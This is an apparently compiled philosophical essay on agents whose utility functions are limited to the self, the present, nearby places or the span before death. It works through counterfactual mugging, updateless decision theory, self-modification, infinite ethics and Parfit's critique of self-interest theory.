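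Spohn acknowledges that this step doesn't follow from the averaging. He denies that the argument begs the question, because it also needs the averaging, but he is unsure how much it adds to older arguments. People seldom plan without knowing the date, though he suggests that imagining such ignorance is enough. The argument also rests on the premise that utilities measured from now stay constant and that utilities of dates derive from them. An agent with a fixed date of death can reject that premise, so the argument applies only to moving limits.

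The averaging rule is useful even without Spohn's conclusion, because it describes how someone with a sharp horizon chooses when she has lost track of time. If Ann thinks today is equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday and has to choose at once, Wednesday's 9 is worth 4.5 to her and Tuesday's 5 is worth 5, so she takes the 5. She would give up as much as 2 to see a calendar first, since she would then take the 5 if it is Monday and the 9 if it is Tuesday, an average of 7.

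### When the agent divides

Wei Dai describes a similar conflict between an agent and its copies in the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?* Suppose a machine is about to copy Ann, who cares only about her own experiences. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, Ann regards both copies as her future selves, so she hopes that the copy will choose the 2 units for the other. That gives the two copies an average of 1 instead of 1/2, and she would have the same preference if she added their pleasure instead of averaging it. But the copy that chooses would get 1 unit or nothing for itself, so it takes the 1. Dai concludes that Ann would want to rewrite herself into some other kind of agent before the machine starts.

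Whether Ann's preferences change depends on how she identifies her successors. If she counts only the person who keeps her original body, and that person makes the choice, she prefers the 1 both before and after the duplication. If the duplicate chooses, Ann wants it to give 2 to the original, but it will keep 1 for itself. On this account the duplicate is somebody else, so Ann's own preferences haven't changed.

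If both copies face the choice, each gets 1 if both are selfish and 2 if both are generous. Copies that treat their decisions as linked can avoid the worse outcome without caring about each other. In Dai's version, only one copy chooses, so it gets nothing in return for being generous.

### Counterfactual mugging

A more extreme conflict arises between an agent's preferences before a coin toss and its preferences after it sees the result. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), an honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ · 10,000 − ½ · 100 = $4,950. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing.

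Dai says that two of his three designs for a selfish agent refuse to pay. An agent that values its own perceptions refuses because it has seen tails and will never perceive the $10,000. An agent that stops caring about anyone who has not shared its observations refuses because it no longer cares about the person who would have seen heads, even though that person would have been itself. The third agent has a utility function that contains a fixed description of one individual, and it follows the policy that looked best at the start. It pays because the description still covers that individual in the heads world.

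Commenters on the post disagree about whether AIXI, Dai's example of the perception-based design, would pay Omega. A simplified version considers only two environments, one for each side of the coin. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it rules out the heads environment and refuses to pay. One commenter objects that the full AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations, and that it isn't clear how anyone would explain Omega's offer to it. The programs that fit the explanation might also be ones in which paying brings a reward.

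An unselfish agent, such as someone who would give all the winnings to a hospital, will also refuse if she considers only the world in which the coin landed tails. She can change her answer by changing how she makes decisions, without changing her goal. But an agent that has stopped caring about anyone who saw heads refuses because of its goal.

The refusal also doesn't depend on attitudes to gambling. Suppose Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that cares about what would have happened to it after the other result pays and is certain to gain $9,900, while one that doesn't care refuses and gets nothing.

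### Freezing the reference or rewinding it

An agent that foresees such conflicts can end them in two ways. It can freeze its present values by replacing "me" or "today" with a fixed description of whatever the word now refers to. Or it can return to the values it had before its observations changed them. Dai expects the kind of artificial agent that drops people from those it cares about to choose freezing, because it would judge the change by its current values, and freezing those values serves them best. A human might instead come to think that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and want to undo it.

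| Situation | No repair | Freeze now | Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, with a two-day horizon | Wants the 5, later takes the 9 | Takes the 5 | Takes the 9 |
| A copy choosing after the split | Keeps 1 | Keeps 1 | Gives 2 |
| Omega has just announced tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

Freezing fixes whatever preferences the agent has at that moment. If Ann freezes "today and tomorrow" on Monday, she takes the 5 and wakes on Wednesday with nothing left to value. If she freezes it on Tuesday, she takes the 9 and has nothing left to value on Thursday. A copy that freezes its values after the split keeps caring only about itself. If Ann had frozen hers before the split, the description could have covered both copies. An agent that freezes after Omega announces tails still refuses to pay this time. It will pay the next time Omega makes the offer, because it cares about itself under both results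 of a future toss.

Rewinding gives the answers the agent would have approved in advance, but it can remove the limit altogether. Dai points out that an agent that rewinds to before its first observation is no longer selfish, because at that point it cared about everyone. Under the averaging rule, something similar seems to happen to a horizon. If Ann goes back to not knowing the date, and any day in a long calendar is equally likely to be today, she gives nearly every date the same weight. She takes the 9 because she no longer favours the near future. Rewinding part of the way would keep some of her bias, but she would have to choose where to stop.

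Dai also considers leaving the conflict unresolved. Someone might keep a decision theory that looks irrational because she values having one that isn't too alien. He does not decide which course is best.

### The selfish agent that made no commitment

A selfish agent can accept that it would have benefited from committing itself earlier and still deny that this gives it a reason to act now as the commitment would have required, since it made no commitment and its present values favour refusing. Suppose a predictor runs a detailed simulation of Ann, in which she sees a bomb in the left of two boxes. The right box is safe but costs $100. If the simulated Ann takes the left box anyway, the predictor leaves the real left box empty. If she takes the right box, he puts a bomb in the real left box.

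Ann sees a bomb. If she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice can't affect her. If she is real, the left box will burn her. She cares only about herself, so she takes the right box. Before she opened her eyes, she would gladly have committed to taking the left box, because the predictor never puts a real bomb in front of someone with that policy.

Ann's choice is hard to fault by the values she has when she makes it, but her argument doesn't justify keeping those values. If she survives and can easily rewrite herself, she has a reason to do so before the next predictor arrives. She could adopt a policy that, from then on, serves everyone who is in her present situation. But that would freeze her values, and she would no longer be selfish in the way the argument assumes. A person who can't reliably rewrite herself may face the conflict for the rest of her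 life.

Uncertainty about whether she is a simulation doesn't help her as long as she is selfish in this sense. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if he predicts that the agent will leave a further $1,000 behind. An agent that thinks it has an equal chance of being the real agent or the predictor's simulation expects to gain $499,500 by leaving the $1,000. It can reason this way even if it considers only what its action causes, because the simulation's action causes the predictor to fill the box. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in a wide class of problems though not in all, an agent that reasons only about what its action causes can accept the policy that looked best in advance if it has suitable beliefs of this kind.

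The calculation counts the real agent's money as a gain even if the agent choosing is the simulation. If the simulation cares only about what it will receive itself, the million no longer counts. Leaving the $1,000 then has an expected cost of $500, so the agent takes both boxes.

### Updateless decision theory

An agent that follows updateless decision theory pays Omega because paying was the best policy before the toss, and it would not need the contract that Ann bought on Monday. It can still learn from evidence. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version of the mugging with smaller sums, in which Omega tosses a coin of unknown bias, asks for $10 if it lands on one side and pays $100 if it lands on the other. The agent first watches some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent uses them to estimate the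 bias, and pays if the side that costs it money has a probability below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent ignores the tosses and pays.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids conflicts between the agent's preferences on Monday and on Tuesday by excluding the values that cause them. Its utility function takes a whole history of the world as input, without marking any individual as the agent or any time as the present. The function can give different copies different weights, but it can't change those weights in response to what the agent sees. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, says that the theory "solves" the problem of indexical values only by assuming that the agent has none. Humans seem to have such values, and he doesn't know what they should do about it.

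A commenter on that post compares selfishness between copies, who exist at the same time, to hyperbolic discounting, where a person's earlier and later selves disagree. The commenter argues that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and that a rational agent would settle such disagreements by negotiating with itself. Dai replies that he still considers most of the problems he listed wide open. The proposal also doesn't specify the terms of the settlement. In Ann's case, Monday's self has nothing to bargain with unless it can bind Tuesday's self, and the 5 is the only thing Tuesday's self can offer that Monday's self would live to value.

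### Agents that keep their own properties

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would leave itself unchanged if it could rewrite itself. They treat the agent at each moment of decision separately, and say that the agent at one moment trusts the agent at another if it would not prefer to modify it. By this definition, Ann on Monday doesn't trust Ann on Tuesday, since she would give something up to change what Ann on Tuesday does. They also say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them over time.

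Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then act as if it had. So if utility depends only on outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The researchers don't find this very satisfying, because the agent settles everything it will ever do in a single calculation and never really has to trust itself at another moment.

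They therefore turn to an earlier version of the theory, in which the agent chooses each action separately. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses twice between a red and a green button, and its memory of the first choice is wiped in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. To prove that such an agent doesn't strictly prefer to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that problems like this don't arise. They also assume that each rewriting changes the agent's response to only one observation, and that the agent can judge how good a future choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present their results as mathematical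 sketches.

All of these theorems use one utility function for every decision. An agent that values only what happens before a named person's death, or within a named place, can meet that condition because its utility depends only on the history of the world. An agent that values only what happens today and tomorrow can't, because it values a benefit due on Wednesday at 0 on Monday and at 9 on Tuesday. To apply the theorems to this agent, a designer must first replace "today" with a fixed date, and the theorems give no reason to prefer Monday's version to Tuesday's.

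## What does the agent choose when options differ only far away or after its death?

Ann has two wills on her desk. One leaves her land to people who will look after it, and the other leaves it to a company that will poison the river for centuries. Nobody will know which one she signs until she is dead, so the rest of her life goes equally well either way. If she values only what happens before she dies, and the rest of her life is worth 60 to her, then signing either one is worth 60.

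The wills have equal utility for Ann, and multiplying all her utilities by the same number or adding a constant to them doesn't change that. She does not want the river poisoned, but she has no reason to prevent it. She may therefore sign either will, for example by taking whichever is on top of the pile.

Suppose the company offers her a cup of coffee worth 0.001 if she signs its will. That will is now worth 60.001 to her, so she signs it. If the other heirs offer her a coffee worth 0.002, she signs theirs. Anyone who cares what happens after Ann's death can therefore get her cooperation by offering her a tiny benefit. However, most of the people who would drink from the river haven't been born yet, so they can't make an offer.

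Exact ties are also rare. One will may take longer to read, or signing it may require a slightly longer walk to the lawyer. Ann will usually prefer one of the two, but for reasons unrelated to the river.

### Four kinds of result

Someone appalled by the poisoned river may call Ann's utility function defective. But a function can give an unwelcome result in several ways, which need different remedies.

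| Result | Case | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Two wills that leave Ann's own life the same | 60 and 60 |
| Undefined value | A grant to "the town I am in next year", when next year Ann will have no successor, or one copy in each of two towns | No single number |
| Dependence on an arbitrary parameter | A clinic 1,050 metres from Ann's door, when "near" could mean within a kilometre or within a mile | Zero or full value |
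| A definite answer that outsiders find bad | Ann can warm her street by burning tyres, and the smoke will fall on a town 50 km away | Burning is better |

Another preference can break a tie. If Ann's designer adds a mild concern for rivers, Ann can use it to choose between the wills without giving up anything she already wants.

An undefined value causes more trouble. Suppose an option has a 99.9 per cent chance of giving Ann a life worth 60 and otherwise leaves two copies of her, with no rule about which one is "me". Expected utility is a sum over both outcomes, and the copying outcome has no defined value, so the option has no expected utility, however unlikely the copying is.

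A partial remedy is to rank two options only if every candidate for "me" ranks them the same way. Meacham's *Too Much of a Good Thing* takes this approach to a similar case, in which someone can leave two children as they are, with utilities of 1 and 3, or fuse them into one child with a utility of 2. It isn't clear which of the two the fused child should count as, so Meacham makes the comparison both ways, each time giving the other child a utility of 0 under fusion. Leaving the children alone comes out ahead by 2 in both comparisons, so he rejects the fusion. By the same method, Ann can prefer a grant that does 5 units of good in each town to one that does 4 in each, but she still can't rank a grant to one town against a grant to the other.

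For the clinic, every radius gives a definite value, but the words "near me" don't determine the radius. A designer can look for this problem by varying the radius over the range the description allows and checking whether the agent's choice changes. A clinic next door counts under any reasonable radius.

In the smoke case, Ann gives the distant town no weight, and she burns the tyres under every reading of "near". *Locality of goals* warns that a system with a goal in its environment may destroy any value that the goal leaves out. Defining the goal more precisely would not change Ann's choice, so a designer would have to change what she wants.

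### When both limits apply

Suppose Ann must choose between option A, which brings 10 units of value near her home after her death, and option B, which brings 10 units far away during her life. If her utility function counts only value that is both near her home and before her death, both options are worth zero to her, so they tie.

If either condition is enough, the designer has to decide how the two combine. Let N be the value near Ann's home at any time, and let L be the value anywhere before her death. Adding them gives

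U = N + λ · L

where λ is an exchange rate between them. Option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 10λ, so A is better if λ is below 1. Setting λ to 1 may look natural when N and L both count healthy years. But neither "near my home" nor "before I die" implies that a healthy year abroad now is worth as much to Ann as one on her street in a century.

The designer could instead count each benefit that meets at least one condition once, at full value. That makes A and B equal, as adding does when λ is 1. The two methods differ for a benefit that meets both conditions, such as option C, which brings 6 near Ann's home during her life.

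| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions required | 0 | 0 | 6 | C |
| Either condition enough, counted once | 10 | 10 | 6 | A or B |
| Added, with λ = 1/2 | 10 | 5 | 9 | A |
| Added, with λ = 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 | C |
| Added, with λ = 2 | 10 | 20 | 18 | B |

The same problem affects Ann's original three projects. If she values only benefits that meet both conditions, she opens the clinic, because it provides 50 healthy years on her street within her lifetime. If she adds the two values, she opens the clinic when λ is below 4/7 and pays for famine relief when λ is above 4/7. The sea wall is worth nothing to her under any of these rules, because all of its benefits occur abroad after her death.

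Gradual weights on distance and time also imply an exchange rate. If Ann multiplies distant value by 0.1 and value after her death by 0.5, option A is worth 5 and option B is worth 1. Her choice depends on two parameters that the designer may have set for unrelated reasons.

Option A has a value only because "near my home" is a fixed limit. If the limit moves with Ann, a benefit that arrives after her death can be near her only if she still has a location. The designer could use her burial place, but then she could raise her utility by arranging to be buried in a prosperous town.

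### Harm exported to another agent

Suppose Ann and Ben live 5,000 km apart, and each values only their own surroundings. Each can build a factory that improves those surroundings by 1 but sends out pollution that makes the other's worse by 3. The table lists Ann's result first, then Ben's.

| | Ben doesn't build | Ben builds |
|---|---|---|
| Ann doesn't build | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| Ann builds | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

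Ann is better off by 1 if she builds, whatever Ben does. The same is true of Ben, so both build, and each ends up 2 worse off than if neither had built. Neither has miscalculated, and neither utility function contains a tie or a gap.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if the aims it gives each person are achieved less well when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does. "Make your own surroundings as good as possible" is such a theory. Parfit argues that this does not refute a theory of individual rationality, such as the theory that each person should pursue his own interests, because such a theory isn't meant to be good for people as a group. He considers it a more serious objection to a moral theory, which is meant to guide everyone. Ann's utility function only describes what Ann wants, so it is closer to a theory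 of individual rationality.

Parfit also observes that a theory can't be self-defeating in this way if it gives everyone the same aims. If Ann and Ben each cared equally about both places, each would see that building does 1 unit of good and 3 of harm, so neither would build.

They don't need to care equally. If Ann gives Ben's surroundings a weight of *w*, building is worth 1 − 3*w* to her, so she stops when *w* is above one third. Of the weight functions discussed earlier, Rachlin's hyperboloid gives a weight of only 0.12 at 5,000 km, so she would still build, but she would stop under the rule that gives half weight to everything beyond the neighbourhood.

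Ann and Ben could also make an agreement without changing what they want, since each would give up a gain of 1 to avoid a loss of 3. An enforceable fine of more than 1 for building would be enough to make them keep it. But if Ann also values nothing after her death, a fine due after she dies will not deter her. An agreement is also harder to reach among many people. Suppose a thousand agents each gain 1 by spreading a loss of 3 evenly over all the others. Each agent still ends up 2 worse off, but loses only about 0.003 to any one of the others and so has little reason to negotiate with that agent.

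Harm exported into the future is different because the first generation exports it without receiving any. Suppose each generation can gain 1 by imposing a loss of 3 on the next. If they all do so, the first generation ends up with 1 and each later one with −2. The first generation is better off than if nobody had exported harm, so the practice isn't collectively self-defeating in Parfit's sense. Later generations would gladly compensate the first for stopping, but they can't make a deal with people who died before they were born.

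### Distant value as a tie-breaker

A cautious fix for the case of the two wills is to rank options by what happens near Ann before she dies, and to consider everything else only to break ties. Ann then signs the will that protects the river. But if someone offers her a cup of coffee to sign the other will, she signs that one, however many people depend on the river, because the coffee means the options are no longer tied.

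This ordering can't be expressed as a utility function if near value can be any real number. Each level of near value would need its own interval on the number line, so that distant value could vary without ever outweighing near value, and the line can't fit that many separate intervals.

*On infinite ethics*, an essay about how moral theories should compare infinite worlds, describes a rule with a similar structure. Under it, an agent maximises the probability of infinite pleasure minus the probability of infinite pain, and perhaps uses finite amounts to break ties. The essay remarks that such ties don't really come up in practice. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) uses the term "fanaticism" for the strange consequences of giving infinite goods absolute priority over finite ones. In Ann's case, a cup of coffee has absolute priority, and the tie-breaker matters just as rarely.

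The designer could make ties more common by ignoring small differences in near value. For example, Ann could treat any difference of less than 0.01 as a tie and then compare distant value.

| Option | Near value | Distant value |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 20 |
| Q | 0.006 | 10 |
| R | 0.012 | 0 |

The agent prefers P to Q and Q to R because the near values in each pair are close, so she chooses by distant value. But she prefers R to P because their near values differ by 0.012. Someone could charge her a tiny fee for each swap from R to Q to P and back to R, and repeat this indefinitely.

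Rounding near value before comparing options removes the circle, but it makes Ann's choice depend on an arbitrary rounding rule. If she rounds to the nearest hundredth, Q and R tie at 0.01 and she chooses Q for its distant value. If she rounds down, only R reaches 0.01, so she chooses R.

### A small weight on every place

Another option is to give everything outside Ann's limits a small positive weight ε. If poisoning the river would cause people to lose 10,000 healthy years and ε is one in a million, Ann counts the damage as a loss of 0.01. She would not poison the river for a coffee worth 0.001, but she would for a lunch worth 0.02.

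A weight this small has little effect on exported harm. Ann builds her factory unless she gives Ben's surroundings a weight above one third, and an agent with a weight that high is no longer very local. At a weight of one in a million, she would refrain only if the damage were more than a million times her gain.

In a large world, however, a small weight can have too much effect. The roughly eight billion people alive today, weighted at one millionth each, together count for as much as 8,000 neighbours. If 2,000 people live within a kilometre of Ann, distant people have more influence on her choices than her neighbours do, and people not yet born would add to that. In an infinite world with infinitely many happy people, a constant weight makes the total infinite whatever Ann does.

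The weights have to shrink with distance to keep the total finite, but Bostrom points out that this may not be enough, because value may grow faster than the weights shrink. Even if value only doubles from one place to the next while the weight halves, every place contributes the same amount and the total is infinite. Multiplying the value of every place by a million then makes no difference to the total, a point Bostrom makes about a related scheme in *On infinite ethics*. He concludes that the weights would have to fall to zero at some distance, leaving an "ethics-free zone" beyond it, and that even this would fail if a single place could contain infinite value.

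Ann's designer can keep the utility of every outcome finite by capping how much any one place matters to Ann and using weights that add up to a finite number. That option is not open to the moral theories Bostrom examines, in which the value of a world is the sum of the value of its parts, so some worlds must have infinite value. Bostrom notes that a person's own preferences don't have to work this way. Someone who refuses to stake everything on a tiny chance of heaven may not want heaven infinitely much.

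The result is still odd in an infinite world. Suppose one person lives in each room of an endless row. The room nearest to Ann has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, so the rooms after the first have a combined weight of 1/2. One person with a life worth 1 in the nearest room therefore balances infinitely many people with lives worth −1 in the others. *On infinite ethics* raises the same objection to weights based on how easily each place can be described.

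### A ball that expands without limit

A designer can also try to do without a radius or weights. Ann draws a ball around herself, adds up the differences in value between two options inside it, and repeats this with ever larger balls. If one option is better in every ball beyond some size, she chooses it. In a finite world, the ball eventually contains everything, so she chooses the option with the most total value.

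The method can also compare some infinite worlds. In one of Bostrom's examples, a person has always existed and will never die. His days alternate between values of 3 and 2 in one version of his life, and between 4 and 0 in the other. Both totals are infinite, but any period of at least four days contains more value in the first version.

Now imagine an infinite line of places numbered in both directions. Option X is better than option Y by 1 at every place from 1 upward, and worse by 1 at every place from 0 downward. Ann stands at place *c* and counts everything within *r* places of her. If *r* is large enough to reach both parts of the line, her ball contains c + r places where X is better and r − c + 1 places where it is worse. The difference is

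(c + r) − (r − c + 1) = 2c − 1

The radius cancels out, so the difference stays the same as the ball grows, but Ann's own position remains in the formula.

| Ann's place | X minus Y in every large ball | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −21 | Y |
| 0 | −1 | Y |
| 1 | 1 | X |
| 10 | 19 | X |

At place 10, Ann would give up almost 19 units of value to get X, while Ben, at place −10, would give up almost 21 to prevent it. They never agree, even though each of their balls eventually includes any given place. Ann's own preference also reverses if she walks one step from place 0 to place 1. If she expects to take that step, she has the same reason as an agent with a moving limit to restrict her later choices in advance.

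A utility function can give every location the same weight and still depend on where the agent is. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, define impartiality as giving every location the same weight. The expanding ball meets this definition, since a unit of value counts fully as soon as the ball reaches it. But the order in which the ball reaches things depends on where Ann is, and the order can change the result of an infinite sum.

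If Ann is lost, she can average 2c − 1 over the places where she might be. If she is equally likely to be at −3 or 5, the average is 1 and she chooses X. But some probability distributions, such as the bell-shaped Cauchy distribution, have no average because extreme values are too likely. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports such a distribution for the total value of humanity's future. If so, ranking options by expected total value alone would make no real option better than any other. If Ann's probabilities for where she is followed such a distribution, she couldn't choose between X and Y by averaging.

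### Requiring every starting place to agree

The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a stricter principle in 1997. It ranks one world above another only if the first eventually stays ahead no matter which region the expansion starts from. The ranking then no longer depends on Ann's position, but the principle leaves X and Y unranked.

Bostrom points out another limitation of their principle. It ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another, so an agent can't use it to compare a certain outcome with a gamble. Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, avoids this by comparing expected values. For each place, the agent averages the value there over everything that might happen, then applies the expansion to those averages.

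*On infinite ethics* illustrates the method with two gambles on a row of places. The first gives an even chance of the values 1, 1, 1, 1, … or 1, 2, 3, 4, …, so its average values at each place are 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, … The second gives an even chance of −1, 0, −1, 0, … or 1, 4, 9, 16, …, so its averages are 0, 2, 4, 8, … The agent chooses the second gamble because its average is lower at the first place but higher at every later one.

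Uncertainty can also spread the silence of the stricter principle to ordinary choices. Suppose that repairing a clinic does 5 units of good, but that the repair also has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing the differences between X and Y all along the infinite line. Counting outward from place *c*, its expected advantage is

5 + 0.001 · (2c − 1)

This is positive for most starting places near the clinic, but negative from −2,500 downward. Because the sign depends on the starting place, the principle that treats all starting places alike gives no answer about whether to make the repair. Ann's self-locating rule counts only from where she stands. Under it the repair has an advantage of almost exactly 5, so she goes ahead, which is sensible in this case.

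If two options differ at only finitely many places, a large enough ball contains all the differences, and every starting place gives the same total. The choice of starting place can therefore matter only when options differ at infinitely many places. Bostrom says current physics suggests that we can influence only a finite number of people, but he argues that a reasonable agent should give some probability to physics being wrong about this. In the clinic example, a probability of one in 1,000 was enough to cause trouble.

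Like Vallentyne and Kagan, Meacham adds up differences in expected value, but he rejects an option only if the total is negative whatever order he adds them in. The order can matter even when the differences shrink towards zero. For example, the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.69 as written, but to about −0.11 if we take five negative terms after each positive one. Meacham concludes that both options are permissible in such a case, and his rule also permits both X and Y.

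His reason is that no order is morally or prudentially privileged. Ann can deny this, because her utility function privileges the order of distance from her. But if she uses that order, she can't expect to agree with agents elsewhere.

### When no option stays ahead

Even expanding a ball around a fixed centre may not determine which option is better. Suppose Ann stands at the start of a row that extends in one direction, and the differences in value between two options along it are 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1 and so on. As she counts outward, the running total repeats 1, −1, 0, so neither option stays ahead.

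Bostrom explores a way to get an answer in cases like this. He adds up the value inside a growing ball around the agent and treats the whole sequence of running totals as a hyperreal number, which represents the value of the world. Hyperreal numbers include infinitely large quantities that can be added, compared and multiplied by probabilities. For example, if every place is worth 1, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, 4, …, which represent an infinite number usually written ω. Making one place better by 2 raises the value to ω + 2, so a single good deed increases the value of even an infinite world.

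To compare two such sequences, we check which is larger at "almost all" positions. Mathematicians use an ultrafilter to specify which infinite sets of positions count as almost all of them. For the repeating totals 1, −1, 0, some ultrafilters make Ann's first option better, some make it worse, and some make the two options equal. Bostrom acknowledges that the choice of ultrafilter is arbitrary. The ball removes the need to choose a radius, but it requires choosing an ultrafilter, which is much harder to interpret.

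### Places or people

The expanding ball also makes the spacing of good things matter. *On infinite ethics* describes an endless line of planets, each with a perfect society that will never have contact with the others. Pulling all the planets an inch closer together, which nobody on them would notice, puts more of them inside every large ball. This advantage grows without limit as the ball expands, so it outweighs any finite number of new planets full of misery.

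The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the underlying conflict. A principle of this kind respects dominance, so it ranks one world above another if the first is at least as good at every location and better at some. But it can rank two worlds differently when they contain the same values in a different order, if infinitely many of the values have moved.

A designer could try to avoid this by attaching value to people instead of places, but valuing people and valuing places can lead to opposite choices. Cain (1995), in *Infinite utility*, shows that one action can have produced more total utility than another by every point in time, even though the other is better for every individual. In an example from *On infinite ethics*, adapted from Arntzenius, an endless series of people live in a room one after another. They can each have 100 happy years or 1,000 slightly less happy years.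 The longer lives are better for every person, but the room contains more happiness at every moment if the lives are short.

"Everything counts, starting from here" doesn't specify whether Ann should add up what happens in the room as time passes, in which case she prefers the short lives, or compare what each person gets, in which case she prefers the long ones.

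## Is there a reason to draw the line at the self, at here or at death?

Even if Ann chooses a radius, decides which copies count as her and specifies how her death affects her utility, she may still be unable to say why value should stop at these points. She minds her own toothache more than Ben's, even when his hurts just as much. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw that a similar question arises within a single life. If an egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness, anyone can ask him why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year.

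### Adding "now" or dropping "me"

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) turns Sidgwick's question into an objection to the self-interest theory, according to which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself over his whole life. He compares that theory with two rivals.

| Theory | Special status for one person | Special status for one time |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | No | No |
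| Self-interest theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |

On the present-aim theory, a person has most reason to do what would best fulfil the desires he has when he acts. Parfit calls the self-interest theory incompletely relative, because its reasons hold only for me but at every time. "I" refers to whoever is thinking, just as "now" refers to the time of the thought, and a person making a decision asks "What shall I do now?" Restricting the reasons to "now" as well gives the present-aim theory, and dropping "me" gives impartial benevolence. The self-interest theory does neither, so it needs a defence. Parfit concedes that the analogy between "I" and "now" is only formal, since times don't otherwise resemble people. He sees no need to add "here", because someone who is here can't also be elsewhere. That would change if a person could be in several places at once, as Ann is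 if both of her copies count as her.

The present-aim theory, which bases reasons on what an agent wants now, doesn't require living for the moment. Suppose Ann is in agony that will end for good in a minute. If she presses a button, the agony will stop at once but return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. If Ann valued only her present state of mind, she would press the button, which Parfit considers absurd. The present-aim theory doesn't require her to press it, because one of her present desires is to avoid fifty years of agony.

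An agent that maximises a utility function acts on the preferences it has when it chooses, so it fits the present-aim theory whether those preferences cover its whole life, a single street or everyone. Parfit's argument therefore doesn't make any of these functions incoherent, but it does challenge one way of defending them. If Ann says that her own pains count because they are hers, someone who favours the present can equally say that today's pains count because they are happening today.

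Parfit's *Rationality and Time* describes a man called Proximus, who cares more about the near future simply because it is near. He knowingly postpones a mild pain even though this will make it much worse. A self-interest theorist can object that a difference in when a pain comes is not a difference in how much it hurts. Parfit thinks this is an excellent argument, but points out that a difference in who feels the pain isn't a difference in how much it hurts either. The theorist may answer that the later pain will still be Proximus's own. Parfit replies that this shows only that time and personal identity differ, not that identity matters and time doesn't.

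Most people also think that timing can matter. Parfit imagines waking in hospital without knowing whether he had an agonising ten-hour operation yesterday and has forgotten it, or will have a one-hour operation later today. He would much prefer the ten hours of past pain, and expects most people to agree. Our inability to change the past doesn't explain this preference, because prisoners who can't escape torture are also relieved when it is over.

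The self-interest theorist can also reply that reasons extend over time. If Ann will have a reason next year to want a pension, she has a reason to save for one now. Parfit tests this claim on past desires. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would later lose that desire. He did lose it, without coming to think less of poetry. If reasons extended over time, he would have a strong reason to write poems now, which he finds hard to believe. But if he can ignore a desire because it is past, the theorist has to explain why he can't ignore one because it is in the future.

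Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, also rejects the self-interest theory, but finds these arguments about time unpersuasive. He doesn't see why people who find the theory intuitively plausible should need a special argument for treating persons and times differently. Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he wouldn't give to the smell of eucalyptus, without arguing for it. Adams seems right that explanations have to end somewhere. But Proximus can also end his explanation at his preference for the near future, so Adams's reply defends that preference as well as Ann's preference for herself.

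### The unity of a life

A more substantial defence is that a life, unlike a day, is a real unit. Sidgwick wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that he did not see how to prove it irrelevant to a person's ultimate aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* considers what he might have had in mind, such as the fact that each person has their own history and memories, and perhaps special access to their own thoughts. Utilitarians accept all of this without becoming egoists. Each person also belongs to a family, a country and a species, and it is hard to see why the individual's point of view should be less arbitrary than the point of view of any of these groups.

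Parfit argues against the idea that a person's unity over time is deep. On his Reductionist view, a person's continued existence consists in physical and psychological continuity, such as links of memory, intention and character, and involves no further fact. He compares a person to a nation, whose existence involves nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on their territory.

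Some philosophers conclude that, on this view, nobody has a reason to be specially concerned about his own future. Parfit calls this the Extreme Claim. He thinks it is defensible, but so is the opposite claim, that the continuities themselves justify special concern. He reports that he became less concerned about his own future when he became a Reductionist, though he still cares about it much more than about a stranger's.

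His other argument, which assumes less, is that if what matters is the strength of the psychological links, and these weaken over the years, Ann can reasonably care less about herself at eighty than about herself next week. A defender of self-interest can answer that an unbroken chain of these links is enough. Ann may remember being sixty when she is eighty, and being forty when she is sixty, even if at eighty she remembers nothing of being forty. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that young people sometimes dread becoming someone they wouldn't like and see no reason to provide for that person. Their attitude would make no sense if a chain were enough. But other people do care about such distant selves, so intuition doesn't settle the matter.

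If Ann accepted Parfit's view, she would weight each year of her life by how many psychological links connect her present self to her self in that year, rather than weighting all years equally. These weights need not make her preferences reverse as she ages. If each year removes some fraction of the remaining links, the weights behave like chances of survival, and the ratio between the weights of any two later years stays the same.

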